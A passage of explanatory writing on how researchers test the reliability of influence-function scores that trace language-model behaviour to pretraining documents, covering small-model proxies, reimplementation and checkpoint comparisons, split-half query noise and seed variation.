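Using small models replaces some noise with bias. Training ten models that each take 175 times less compute than a large model requires about 6% of the large model's pretraining compute, and averaging their scores removes most of the noise. But if large models learn from different texts than small ones do, the averaged scores will be stable without accurately describing the large model. Small models are therefore more promising for comparing data sources or tracing simple facts than for explaining abstract behaviour.

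### Checks that need only one pretraining run

The easiest check is to recompute the scores with different software or settings. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked 5 million documents for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers compared their influence-function code with a public version, which can't handle models above about 1 billion parameters. On average, 46.7 of the top 50 documents were the same. Dai and colleagues estimated the curvature once with the actual next words and once with words sampled from the model, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.998. These checks can reveal programming errors and noise in the estimator, but they don't vary the trained weights.

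When there are many queries, the noise they introduce is also easy to measure by splitting them into two random halves, averaging the scores within each half and correlating the averages. If that correlation is 0.6, the formula for averaging independent noise predicts a correlation of 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6), or 0.75, between averages from two full-sized sets of queries.

Researchers can also compare scores across saved checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues ranked examples by how much each pushed the model towards the weights from step 140,000, and compared this with the ranking for the final weights, from step 143,000. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.997, but much earlier end points gave markedly different rankings. The close agreement between the late checkpoints shows that the scores don't depend on the exact stopping point, though comparing late checkpoints from one run can't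 replace comparing separate seeds.

One can test whether the scores predict a real change by continuing training with and without the top-ranked texts and comparing the effect with that of random texts. One can also repeat a short stretch of pretraining without those texts if the developer saved the model's state and the data order. Both tests measure effects on the existing model, so they miss anything the texts taught it earlier.

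Measuring the variation between runs requires separate pretraining runs, so it has to be done on smaller models. Dai and colleagues needed a median of 23 hours on one H100 processor to train each of their 67-million-parameter models. Training five such models takes about 115 hours, and comparing their scores for the same queries gives a direct estimate of seed noise. Applying that estimate to a much larger model also requires knowing how the noise changes with size, which can be measured on the public *PolyPythias* models without any new pretraining.
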